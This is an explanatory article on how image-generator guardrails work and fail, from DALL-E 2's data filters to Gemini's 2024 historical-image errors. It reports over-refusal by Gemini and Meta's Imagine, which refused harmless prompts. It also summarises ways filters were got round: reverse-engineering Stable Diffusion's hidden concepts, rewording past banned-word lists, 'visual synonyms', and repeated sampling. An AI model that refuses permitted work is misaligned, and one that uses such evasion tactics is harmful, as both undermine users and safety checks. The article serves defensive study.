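# Anticipating unusual and hostile requests when designing content guardrails for image generators

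## How an image generator decides what to draw and what to refuse

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Most people use one through a chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Programmers can also use the underlying models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The companies that run these services forbid some images, restrict others, and sometimes alter a request before the image model works on it. A guardrail is any rule or mechanism that changes, refuses or blocks an image request or its result. The specification is the written statement of what the system should do for each kind of request and context.

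Designers have to write the rules for what to draw and what to refuse before the requests arrive. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and nobody can list in advance everything they will ask for. Some requests will be innocent but odd, and others will come from people who know the rules and want to get around them.

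### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a teacher making a worksheet on the Second World War types "a German soldier in 1943" into a chat assistant, and the specification allows historical pictures of Nazi Germany, including insignia, but forbids pictures that glorify it. The stages below mostly follow OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for the image model that the company released in September 2026.

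The request first reaches the chat model, the language model that holds the conversation. It can decline to start the image tool, a step OpenAI (2025) described as a first line of defence. It can also use the earlier conversation, which later stages may lack. If the teacher has just spent ten minutes on the battle of Kursk, the chat model can interpret the request in that context. But there is no picture yet, so it can only predict what the image model will produce from five words.

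The five-word prompt doesn't specify the soldier's face, age, posture or background, all of which the picture needs. Prompt rewriting, which automatically alters or expands the user's words before they reach the image model, fills in some of these details. The rewriter documented in Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* is a language model that adds detail to improve the picture. It is on by default for several versions of Imagen, Google's image model. The "thinking mode" in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can also search the web before it draws. Rewriting can serve policy too. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a page on the image model DALL-E 3, described default rewriting that steered requests away from public figures, film-studio characters, and sexual, hateful or violent content.

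The rewriter is therefore the one stage that can change what the user asked for without refusing anything. Products differ in whether they show the rewritten prompt. Google Cloud returns it only when the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. OpenAI's *Images* API reference includes a field for the revised prompt. A programmer who gets a strange picture can use such a field to find out whether the rewriter or the image model caused the problem.

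Next, the prompt-layer check examines the request before the system generates or shows an image. OpenAI uses two such checks. A language model compares the request with the policy and can refuse it. A second model, which the company calls a safety reasoning model, then examines all the text and images that go into the image tool. The request's wording often includes facts that a picture can't show. For example, a portrait of an unknown man looks the same whether the user asked for an invented face or a named neighbour. For edits, the system analyses the uploaded photograph and the instruction together. A snapshot of a colleague and the words "put him in a prison cell" are each harmless alone but can be harmful when combined.

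The image model then draws the picture. Developers can shape this stage in advance by filtering the pictures they train the model on, but the model can still add things that nobody typed. For example, many photographs of German soldiers from 1943 contain a swastika, so a generated picture of such soldiers may well contain one too.

Only the image-layer check, which examines the images themselves and above all the finished output, can detect that swastika. In OpenAI's system, the safety reasoning model also runs this check before the user receives anything. But an image is weaker evidence of purpose than a prompt. The same picture of a soldier beneath a flag could appear on a museum panel or a recruiting poster. Because each check has evidence that the other lacks, OpenAI separately counts the policy-breaking images that only the prompt check would have caught.

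Animation complicates the last check. OpenAI acknowledged that an animated GIF can break the policy through its motion or frame order even when each frame passes on its own, according to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic-language news report on Images 2.6. The company added restrictions for GIFs, some stricter than those for still pictures, but conceded that such violations remain hard to detect.

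After release, monitoring can reveal patterns across many requests that a check of a single request would miss, though it is too late to stop images that have already gone out. A reviewer can learn nothing from one picture of a soldier, but a good deal from forty requested in an evening, each with a new slogan. For suspected biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some accounts where it finds a continuing pattern. When requests come through another company's app, OpenAI may not know which of the app's customers sent them. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide therefore recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a stable, disguised identifier for each user.

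Developers can switch off Google's rewriter, and OpenAI lets them choose between default moderation and a less restrictive "low" setting. Two apps built on the same model can therefore apply different guardrails to the teacher's five-word prompt.

### Five kinds of request

An under-specified request leaves open a detail that the image must show. For example, "a doctor examining a patient" does not specify the sex, age or skin colour of either person, but a picture of the scene has to show them. The designers must therefore either accept whatever the training pictures make most likely or vary these details on purpose.

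When a request is historically specific, the setting largely determines who should appear. "The signing of the American Declaration of Independence" doesn't mention sex or ethnicity, but anyone who knows the event knows roughly who was in the room. The setting can still allow some variety. The German army of the 1940s, for example, raised a legion from Indian prisoners of war, so an accurate crowd of its soldiers would not be perfectly uniform. But someone who asks for a single German soldier in 1943 is unlikely to have that legion in mind.

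Some borderline requests resemble forbidden ones but are allowed under the policy. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test prompts for measuring needless refusals, gives the example of a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the building game Minecraft. A harmless request can також become harmful without changing topic. While the researchers were building the collection, a language model converted a harmless question about what forgery is and how it works into a request for a picture of someone forging a signature on a cheque. They classed the new request, which asked for a demonstration rather than an explanation, as harmful.

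An adversarial request is one meant to get an image the policy forbids. That aim can be hard to identify, because the system has only the prompt and perhaps some user history to go on. Cheng and colleagues mention a prompt for a baby asleep in a puddle of red paint, where the paint stands in for blood. A parent whose toddler had got into the paint cupboard might type the same sentence. Cheng and colleagues leave prompts like this out of their collection because they consider them misuse by people, not a failure of the model. That is sensible for a test of needless refusals, but guardrail designers can't exclude such prompts.

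Malformed requests are the least discussed of the five. A user might write "Make the sky in the attached photo darker" without attaching a photo, send a prompt that stops mid-sentence, or open a new conversation with "same as last time, but blue". The best response is usually to ask the user for what is missing. A system that can't ask has to return an error or make up the missing part.

One request can belong to several kinds at once. "A German soldier in 1943" is historically specific about ethnicity, under-specified about age and rank, and borderline because the uniform may include Nazi symbols.

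### What "out-of-distribution" means for a prompt

In machine learning, the distribution of a set of inputs is roughly how often each kind occurs. An out-of-distribution request is one unlike those that the developers used to design, train or test the guardrail, whether or not the user means harm. This is a matter of degree and depends on the guardrail. For example, a wartime prompt may be out-of-distribution for the rewriting rule because the people who wrote the rule never tried one, even though the image model learned from thousands of wartime photographs. Once the developers add wartime prompts to their tests, such prompts are no longer out-of-distribution.

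Tests can miss a historically specific request even when no one means any harm. Designers who worry about stereotyped pictures of doctors and chief executives will test prompts about those jobs, but may not think to test prompts about a particular period in history. Tests can also miss malformed requests, because people who write test prompts write complete ones and remember to attach the file.

Some hostile requests are familiar. Designers expect blunt demands for forbidden images, and every test set probably includes them. The hostile requests that cause trouble take a form nobody expected.

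### Three errors

Under-blocking means showing the user an image that the policy forbids, and it can happen without a hostile user. If a teacher asks only for "a German soldier in 1943", a rewriter might add a heroic pose, low evening light and a banner overhead, and the image model might turn this into something close to a propaganda poster. The prompt check passed her original wording, which had none of these additions. If the image check then classifies the result as an ordinary historical portrait, the teacher receives a glorifying picture that she never requested.

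Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a request that the policy allows. The prompt check might link "German soldier" and "1943" with extremism and refuse the request, or the image check might detect the swastika on a cap badge and block a picture that the specification permits. It makes little difference to the teacher which check is responsible. Cheng and colleagues count a request as refused if the generator returns no image or a fully masked one.

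The remaining error is a wrong image caused by a well-meant correction. Suppose the rewriter is told to vary a person's ethnicity and sex whenever the prompt doesn't specify them. It turns the teacher's prompt into a request for a Black woman in a 1943 German uniform, and the image model draws her well. The picture contains nothing forbidden, so neither check blocks it, and a company that counted only leaks and refusals would record a success. Google's Gemini made errors of this type in February 2024.

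Corrections unrelated to ethnicity can go wrong in the same way. Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting prompts to reduce needless refusals and found that this often compromised the original meaning. In thinking mode, OpenAI's Images 2.0 answers some risky requests with an altered, permitted image instead of a refusal, a technique called safe completion. This works as intended when the user wanted something forbidden, but a user whom the system has misjudged gets a picture of something else, perhaps with no sign that the request was changed.

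Under-blocking and over-refusal can only be judged against a specification of what the policy allows. Cheng and colleagues concede that no definition of a harmful prompt holds for everyone. If a company bans all Nazi insignia, blocking the cap badge is not over-refusal, though the teacher may still think the policy is a bad one. The wrong image must be judged against what the user asked for, which is harder to write down.

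### Why rules fail on rare requests

A guardrail can seldom test directly for what its designers care about, so it tests for something that usually accompanies it. For example, the rewriting instruction above is meant to apply when the user has left ethnicity open, but the rule checks whether the prompt contains a word for ethnicity. This works for "a doctor" or "a teacher", but it fails for a German soldier in 1943, because the date and nationality imply an ethnicity without naming one. More tuning on doctors and teachers will never reveal this failure, because the rule already handles those prompts correctly. Checks for sensitive words have the same weakness. "Destroy infrastructure" is a reasonable sign of harmful intent in most contexts, but not when the user is playing Minecraft.

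A model that reasons from a written policy ought to do better than a list of words, since it can take a date such as "1943" into account. How much better depends partly on whether the policy specifies how a date should affect the decision, and on whether anyone tested it.

Testing on a random sample of ordinary traffic can easily miss rare requests that are common at scale. Suppose one request in 100,000 is awkward in some particular way, and the developers test 10,000 requests drawn at random. The chance that the sample contains no such request is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the share of awkward requests and $n$ is the sample size. Here that chance is about 90%. Yet at 4 billion images a week, the generator would receive 40,000 of these requests weekly, if each image counts as one request.

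All of this assumes that users send awkward requests by accident, in proportion to how common they are, but an adversary chooses them deliberately. Let $p_i$ be the share of ordinary requests that belong to kind $i$, and $e_i$ the rate at which the guardrail fails on that kind. Ordinary users experience an average failure rate of $\sum_i p_i e_i$, which a kind with a tiny $p_i$ hardly affects even if the guardrail fails on it every time. Someone looking for a forbidden image wants the kind with the largest $e_i$, however rare it is. They can change a word, try again, and use each refusal to work out what the guardrail blocks.

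Users can also send the same prompt repeatedly. Microsoft noted that its rewriter was non-deterministic, so one prompt could lead to many different images, and OpenAI's API will return up to ten images for a single request. If a forbidden image had a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, and monitoring may detect the repetition. But a person who finds wording that works can post it online, and a request too rare to appear in any test may arrive thousands of times the next day.

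## 2022 and 2023: Filtered data, forbidden words and hidden prompt edits

OpenAI opened its image model DALL-E 2 to a small group of researchers and companies in April 2022. Two of its best-known early rivals were Midjourney, a subscription service, and Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download. The guardrails on all three relied heavily on lists of kinds of picture to delete from the training data, words to refuse in a prompt, or concepts to look for in a finished image. Guardrails like these only work well if someone can list nearly every harmful request in advance, though none of the companies seems to have claimed that this was possible.

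At first there was little evidence against it. Early users had made over 3 million images by 18 May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). The company's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, or at most 15 violations per 100,000 such images. But this figure leaves out any violations the systems missed, and OpenAI had limited the preview to trusted users, who are among the least likely to make hostile requests.

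OpenAI did expect worse from a wider public. In the DALL-E 2 system card, it warned that without enough guardrails people could use such models to make many kinds of deceptive and harmful content. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, quotes this warning.

### Deleting pictures before training

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, after deleting those it classed as sexual or graphically violent. A model trained on few such pictures should be bad at drawing them. Filtering the data this way helps both when a user asks for such a picture and when an innocent prompt might otherwise produce one.

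OpenAI had hundreds of millions of pictures, too many to check by hand, so it trained classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. It defined each category, collected a few hundred examples that fitted and a few hundred that didn't, and then improved the classifiers in rounds. In some rounds, people labelled pictures that a classifier had flagged, most of them harmless, so that it would learn to stop flagging harmless ones. This can't reveal the violating pictures that a classifier misses. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different portions of the labelled pictures, noted which violating pictures they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled data for similar ones.

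The company set the final classifiers to favour recall, the share of violating cases that a check catches. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures did not break the content policy. The company accepted this loss because it thought developers could always teach a model more later, but would find it much harder to make a model forget. A separate step removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the data, because earlier models had sometimes reproduced training pictures outright.

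To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as intended, but also fewer images of women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more images of men than of women, while the filtered copy produced almost only images of men.

OpenAI suspected two causes. Internet pictures may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter for sexual pictures would delete more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. The company counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6%.

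Those two figures mean that the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9%. That change seems too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. Perhaps the filter removed far more women from some settings than from others, or perhaps the model exaggerates small imbalances. OpenAI gave no counts for the chief-executive pictures, so it is hard to tell.

OpenAI's remedy was reweighting, which makes some pictures count for more during training. In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter deletes half of the cat pictures and three quarters of the dog pictures. The remaining dataset is two-thirds cats. Counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

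Real pictures don't come sorted like this, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The weight of a picture $x$ is then

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a picture came from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up only the broad categories that the filter had made rarer. A powerful classifier might have learned the filter's exact rule.

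After reweighting, the frequencies of the two words were within about 1% of their original values, one slightly lower and the other slightly higher. (OpenAI's post lists the words in a different order the second time, so it's unclear which word was lower.) This is a good result for a method that doesn't use captions. But reweighting only gives more weight to pictures that passed the filter, so it can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

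For its next model, OpenAI relaxed the broad training-data filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. It also left more unwanted content for the checks on prompts and finished images to catch.

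### Adding words to prompts

Reweighting corrected the imbalance that OpenAI's filters had added, but not the imbalance already present in data from the internet. In April 2022, Vice reported examples from OpenAI's preview material in which "CEO" produced only white-looking men in business suits, while "nurse" produced women.

On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a "new technique" that would make pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the technique worked.

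A user found strong evidence the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". If the system was silently adding a word to the end of prompts, that word would appear on the sign. The pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black" and "Asian".

Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, described in New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). When he asked for a person holding a sign without specifying the sign's text, DALL-E 2 produced a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar prompt for a stick figure in pixel art produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE".

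This was only a handful of pictures shared online. But Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless the prompt does. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that when a prompt described a generic person without specifying race or gender, the system added them, "with weights based on the world's population". The company refused to let the magazine run its own tests, so the full list of words and their usual position in the prompt remain guesswork.

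OpenAI reported that, after the change, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. It did not publish the starting figure. Taken literally, the claim means that at most one user in twelve said so before, since the later share can't exceed 100%. The evaluation measured whether people saw variety, but not whether it suited the scene.

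Offert and Phan granted that anyone comparing pictures from before and after 18 July would have seen a real improvement. They objected that OpenAI had fixed the user instead of the model, by adding words to the user's prompt. Sandra Wachter, of the University of Oxford, called the change a sticking plaster. Such a fix does have advantages, since a company can add it without retraining the model and remove it if it causes trouble. The secrecy is harder to defend, because a user who got an odd picture could not know that the system had changed the prompt.

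Based on OpenAI's published description, the rule also seems to have covered historically specific requests that don't mention race, such as "a Viking chieftain". Google's diversity tuning for Gemini later failed publicly on requests like this. By then, OpenAI had switched from attaching words to prompts to having a language model rewrite them, starting with DALL-E 3.

### Stable Diffusion's list of 17 concepts

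Stability AI announced a release of Stable Diffusion for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to everyone twelve days later. Its developers added a safety filter only three days before the public release. The filter was undocumented, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how it functioned from the public code.

The filter examined finished images. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts both pictures and text into long lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training places a picture close to a caption that describes it. The developers had stored the embeddings of 17 "sensitive concepts". For an image with embedding $x$ and a stored concept $c_i$, the filter calculated

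$$s_i = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and a higher value means a closer match. If any $s_i$ exceeded the threshold for its concept, the user got a black rectangle. A match with any of three further concepts didn't block the image, but it lowered the thresholds for the other 17.

The code contained only the numbers, not the words behind them. The developers told the auditors that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running long lists of candidates through CLIP until the numbers matched. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three further concepts represented depictions of children.

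The list left out violence and gore, so the filter let violent images through. These included violent images of children, because a match with a child concept only made the check for sexual content stricter. The system also put no limits on realistic pictures of real people.

The filter could miss even sexual content because it used a single embedding to summarise the whole picture. If only a small part of a busy scene was explicit, the embedding might be far from every concept on the list. The auditors suggested dividing an image into parts and checking each one.

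The filter also blocked pictures that broke no rule. When the auditors asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the sexual concepts. Fifteen attempts is a small sample, and the auditors didn't search systematically for false alarms. Still, this one would have been hard to predict from the list of concepts.

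Anyone who runs a downloadable image model on their own computer can leave out its filter, which is a separate piece of software. On a hosted service such as DALL-E 2, the checks run on the company's machines, so users can't remove them. The company can also repair a gap for everyone at once or close the accounts of people who keep probing it. A developer gives up these powers when other people have copies of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

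Data filtering lasts longer than an output filter after a model is downloaded, because it shapes the weights themselves. Rando and colleagues thought careful selection of training pictures would probably work much better than any output filter. But OpenAI justified deleting training data generously by arguing that a developer can always teach a model more later. When the weights are downloadable, strangers can also try to train the missing ability back in.

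For app developers who wanted a filter, poor documentation was probably a bigger problem than the fact that it could be removed. The maker of a children's drawing app might have trusted the filter without knowing that it did not block violent images. Hosted services have since moved away from filtering by fixed concepts. DALL-E 3 used classifiers trained on labelled images, and OpenAI's Images 2.5 uses the reasoning model described earlier.

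### Midjourney's banned words

Midjourney kept a list of words that users couldn't use in prompts. MIT Technology Review's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words* (2023) reported that the list included "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "uterine", "urethra" and "cervix". Midjourney called the bans a temporary measure against shocking or gory images. It also banned some religious and political names, including Allah and Xi Jinping.

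Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, discovered the medical bans when she tried to make a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reports that Midjourney and DALL-E 2 both refused its reporter's request for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse. Midjourney accepted "liver" and "kidney" and drew an antique stethoscope, but refused to draw a speculum, the instrument doctors use in gynaecological examinations.

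Midjourney probably banned these words because it aimed for roughly the American film rating PG-13, and its model tended to produce nudity or gore when prompts mentioned women's bodies. Banning the words was much cheaper than changing the model. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies could instead balance or remove sexualised pictures in the training data, but that this was expensive and slow.

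The list refused acceptable prompts and let through others it should have blocked, which Howe described as "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". Users could get past it with small changes of wording that kept the meaning, and some of the resulting pictures contained nudity and injuries that nobody had requested. Users also made anti-abortion images through metaphor, without mentioning abortion directly.

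The false positives affected some users more than others, hindering people who wanted to illustrate cervical screening but not those who wanted to illustrate kidney disease. Artists also complained. One Midjourney user said the bans made it hard to create images with feminist themes, and a DALL-E 2 user asked whether the program was for creative professionals or kindergartners.

A longer list would have let fewer prohibited prompts through but refused more acceptable ones, because a word list blocks both an anatomy poster and pornography when the prompts contain the same banned word. In April 2023 David Holz, Midjourney's founder, told The Intercept that he was testing algorithms that would be "much smarter" and wouldn't depend on banned words. The company relied on the banned-word system until May.

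OpenAI kept its blocklists longer, using them in DALL-E 3 for several categories alongside classifiers that assessed whole messages. For Images 2.0, released in 2026, OpenAI describes text classifiers built specifically to block image requests before generation starts.

### DALL-E 3 and rewriting by a language model

When OpenAI was adding DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, the image generator's guardrails combined most of the earlier methods. ChatGPT could refuse a request, classifiers and blocklists checked the text, a language model rewrote the prompt, and further classifiers checked the finished image. A later stage might catch what an earlier one had missed, so no single list had to be complete.

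GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, rewrote users' prompts. It expanded vague requests into detailed prompts, removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. It also gave people specific attributes when the user had not, which OpenAI calls "grounding". The company had found in an early trial that DALL-E 3 mostly depicted people as white, young and female, so it tuned GPT-4's instructions to make the rewritten prompts describe more varied people.

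This continued the July 2022 policy with a better method, since a language model can in principle avoid adding a random ethnicity to a prompt for a Viking chieftain. The edits were also less hidden. According to The Decoder, anyone could get ChatGPT to print what appeared to be its rewriting instructions, including one to summarise the rewritten prompts for the user. OpenAI had not confirmed that the text was genuine.

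Early versions of the rewriter added too much. They applied a rule about people to a prompt about tiny potato kings in a potato kingdom, which had no people in it, and added two human onlookers, a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. A small addition can also change parts of the image it doesn't describe. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading a newspaper in a park, the image model changed the park as well as the man. OpenAI conceded that its default mix of people might not match the population of any specific culture or region.

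OpenAI also released a prompt rewriter that scored lower than the best one it tested, because the better one would have made the system slower and more complicated. It scored several versions on how well they followed its guidelines for prompts, using a scale that is only meaningful for comparing them. The original instructions scored 60.8, and the tuned instructions, which OpenAI released, scored 64.0. Adding a second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1.

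### Public figures and expert testers

During the DALL-E 2 preview, OpenAI began rejecting attempts to create the likeness of a celebrity or politician, as well as uploads that contained realistic faces. The early trial of DALL-E 3 showed why a list of names was not enough. Out of more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained public figures, and some of those users had not named anyone, because a phrase such as "a famous pop-star" could produce one.

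OpenAI therefore combined a longer blocklist with refusals by ChatGPT, prompt rewriting and a classifier for finished images. In one example, the rewriter changed "Lebron James as a jockey" to "a professional basketball player as a jockey". This keeps most of the joke, but the image model can still draw James from the new description, so the system also needed the classifier.

OpenAI tested the block in two ways. It first used GPT-4 to write 500 requests for public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images the early system made from these requests and in none of the final system's. But even if the true rate were 0.6%, a test of this size would turn up no public figures about 5% of the time.

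The other test used 500 prompts from the trial that were likely to produce public figures, and 0.7% did. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component refused 29.0%, and the rest produced pictures without a public figure. This test is more informative because real users had found wordings that the machine-written requests did not include. Neither test measured how often the block stopped a picture that the policy allowed. OpenAI lifted the general block in March 2025, when it released the image generator described in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025).

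The company also hired outside experts for red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail so that its makers can find and fix faults. They tested for weapons information, disinformation, sexual content and social bias. They found little danger in the weapons category, partly because the model's scientific diagrams were wrong. They had more success with disinformation, where changing the visual style could get past some refusals or make an invented event look more believable. They could also produce images of recognisable public figures from descriptions alone.

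The prompt checks for sexual content had a similar weakness. Testers could get past them by naming harmless things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI called these substitute words "visual synonyms" and took them as a reason to use several layers of checks. It did not present red teaming as a complete search for risks.

### Images more sexual than the prompt

Early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures in response to ordinary prompts, such as one about a person enjoying a picnic. The problem was most noticeable in pictures of women.

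Because the prompts were harmless, OpenAI built a new classifier for finished images. It first labelled the training images according to the prompts that had produced them, but unsafe prompts often produce safe images, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. OpenAI then corrected the labels using a Microsoft service that scores the images themselves.

Like Stable Diffusion's filter, the classifier also had trouble with pictures in which only a small area was explicit. OpenAI took harmless pictures and pasted an explicit one over a fifth of each. It made a matching set by pasting in harmless pictures instead, so that the classifier couldn't just learn to detect pasting. On a test of 64 difficult images, many of them with small explicit areas, the first version caught 1. The final version, which also checked three overlapping sections of each image, caught 50. On a separate test, the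 share of harmless images that the classifier wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

When the classifier flagged an image, the system could have DALL-E 3 draw the prompt again, this time using the classifier to steer the image away from whatever had caused the flag. The person who asked for a picnic could then get a more suitable picture instead of a refusal. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the launch version produced suggestive images 0.7% of the time. OpenAI described this as a drop but did not give the earlier rate.

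## February 2024: Gemini's historical images and the requests Google did not foresee

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to its chat assistant, Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. The pictures came from Imagen 2, a model Google had introduced in December 2023. Three weeks after image generation launched, users were sharing Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform, and Google stopped the assistant from generating any pictures of people.

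Google had tested the model before the launch, but apparently for other problems. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* mentions red teaming, guardrails against violent, offensive or sexually explicit pictures, and filters to stop the model from drawing named people. It doesn't mention pictures that are innocent but historically wrong.

### From launch to pause

Users noticed problems soon after the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024), but the pictures only became big news in the week of 19 February. The popular X account @EndWokeness posted Gemini's results for "America's Founding Fathers", "Vikings" and "the Pope". Reason reported that none of the people shown was white and that at least one of the popes was a woman. Quartz described another user who asked for a "historically accurate depiction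 of a medieval British king" and got a female ruler and a racially diverse set of men. Even a crude rule that checked for words like "historically accurate" would have left that prompt unchanged.

On 21 February Google admitted on X that the feature was "missing the mark", but defended the general idea of showing a wide range of people to users around the world. The next day it paused the generation of images of people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, named Elon Musk among the critics. The episode cost Google's parent company $80 billion in market value, at least temporarily, according to a Bloomberg figure in Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024).

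Google stopped the inaccurate historical images by pausing Gemini's generation of all images of people. This blocked requests for a cartoon of a dog walker as well as requests for a Viking. Presumably Google had no narrower restriction that it trusted.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation on 23 February. Three days later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly". He expected to relaunch it within a few weeks, Reuters reported in *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). The relaunch took six months for paying users and longer for everyone else.

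### What Google confirmed and what outsiders inferred

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) confirmed that Google had "tuned" the feature to show a range of people and that the tuning had gone wrong. He did not mention any hidden edits to users' prompts.

Many outsiders thought hidden edits to prompts were the cause. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* stated as fact that Gemini was rewriting prompts to make the pictures more diverse. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her, was more careful. She wrote in Time that there was "likely a submodule" designed to show darker skin tones.

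The inference is reasonable, given OpenAI's edits since 2022 and Google's own rewriter for Imagen. But Raghavan's word "tuning" could also mean further training of the image model or a standing instruction to the chat model.

The repair depends on whether Google used a written instruction or training. An engineer can add an exception for historical scenes to a written instruction in a few minutes, while retraining takes longer and may disrupt the model's other behaviour. Gemini's six-month pause in generating images of people doesn't show which method Google used, because Google also replaced Imagen 2 with a newer model before ending the pause.

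### Two faults in one launch

The first of the two causes Raghavan gave was that the tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". As a result, a well-meant correction produced inaccurate images.

Raghavan also described what Gemini should have done. A request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, should produce a range of people. Requests for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce the person described, and people in a particular cultural or historical context should look right for that context. This specification is sensible and short, but Raghavan published it after the failure and did not say whether the developers had anything like it beforehand. Either they had one and failed to build or test it properly, or nobody had decided what the right picture was.

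Historical context is harder to handle than an explicit word such as "white", and it may determine one detail but not another. For example, every pope on record has been a man, but the next pope could be of any ethnicity. A picture of a Black pope is therefore a mistake only if the user meant a particular pope or period, while a picture of a female pope is a mistake unless the user wanted fiction.

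The second cause was over-refusal. Raghavan wrote that the model became "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. He did not give examples of these prompts or say how many there were. Platformer cited an observation by the technology newsletter Stratechery that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men.

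Platformer attributed the refusals to prompt rewriting too, but rewriting alone doesn't explain them, because a rewriter only changes requests and some other part of the system has to refuse them. The model may have learned to treat any mention of race as a warning sign. Google had tuned it against violent and sexual pictures and depictions of real people, and tuning against one kind of request can easily make a model more likely to refuse others.

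If that guess is right, each fault made the other harder to work around. A user who asks for a medieval king and gets the wrong people will probably try again with the word "white". That word should switch off the correction for variety, but it could instead trigger a refusal, leaving the user with no wording that worked.

The two faults also need separate tests and fixes. Making the model less cautious would help someone who wants an image of a white veterinarian, but it would not correct inaccurate images of the founding fathers. Refusing all historical prompts would prevent those inaccurate images, but it would replace them with over-refusals.

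### Similar errors at Meta and Adobe

Meta and Adobe, two of Google's big competitors, had trained their image generators on very different pictures. Meta used public Facebook and Instagram images for Imagine, and Adobe used stock photographs, openly licensed pictures and public-domain material for Firefly.

Axios tested Imagine on 1 March 2024, eight days after Google's pause. Many of its pictures of the founding fathers showed a diverse group. The prompt "a group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women, and "Professional American football players" produced only women.

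A group of only Asian women isn't varied. Perhaps Meta's system picked one ethnicity and one sex for each prompt, and the image model then applied them to everyone in the picture. The single words that OpenAI added to prompts in 2022 could have the same effect. This is a guess, because Axios had only the finished pictures.

Imagine also refused too many requests. It produced no picture for "pope", though it drew Black popes when Axios asked for a group of them. In Instagram, it blocked prompts containing words such as "Nazi" or "slave", so a teacher preparing a lesson on abolition could get nothing. Meta may have fixed the historical pictures within days, according to PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024).

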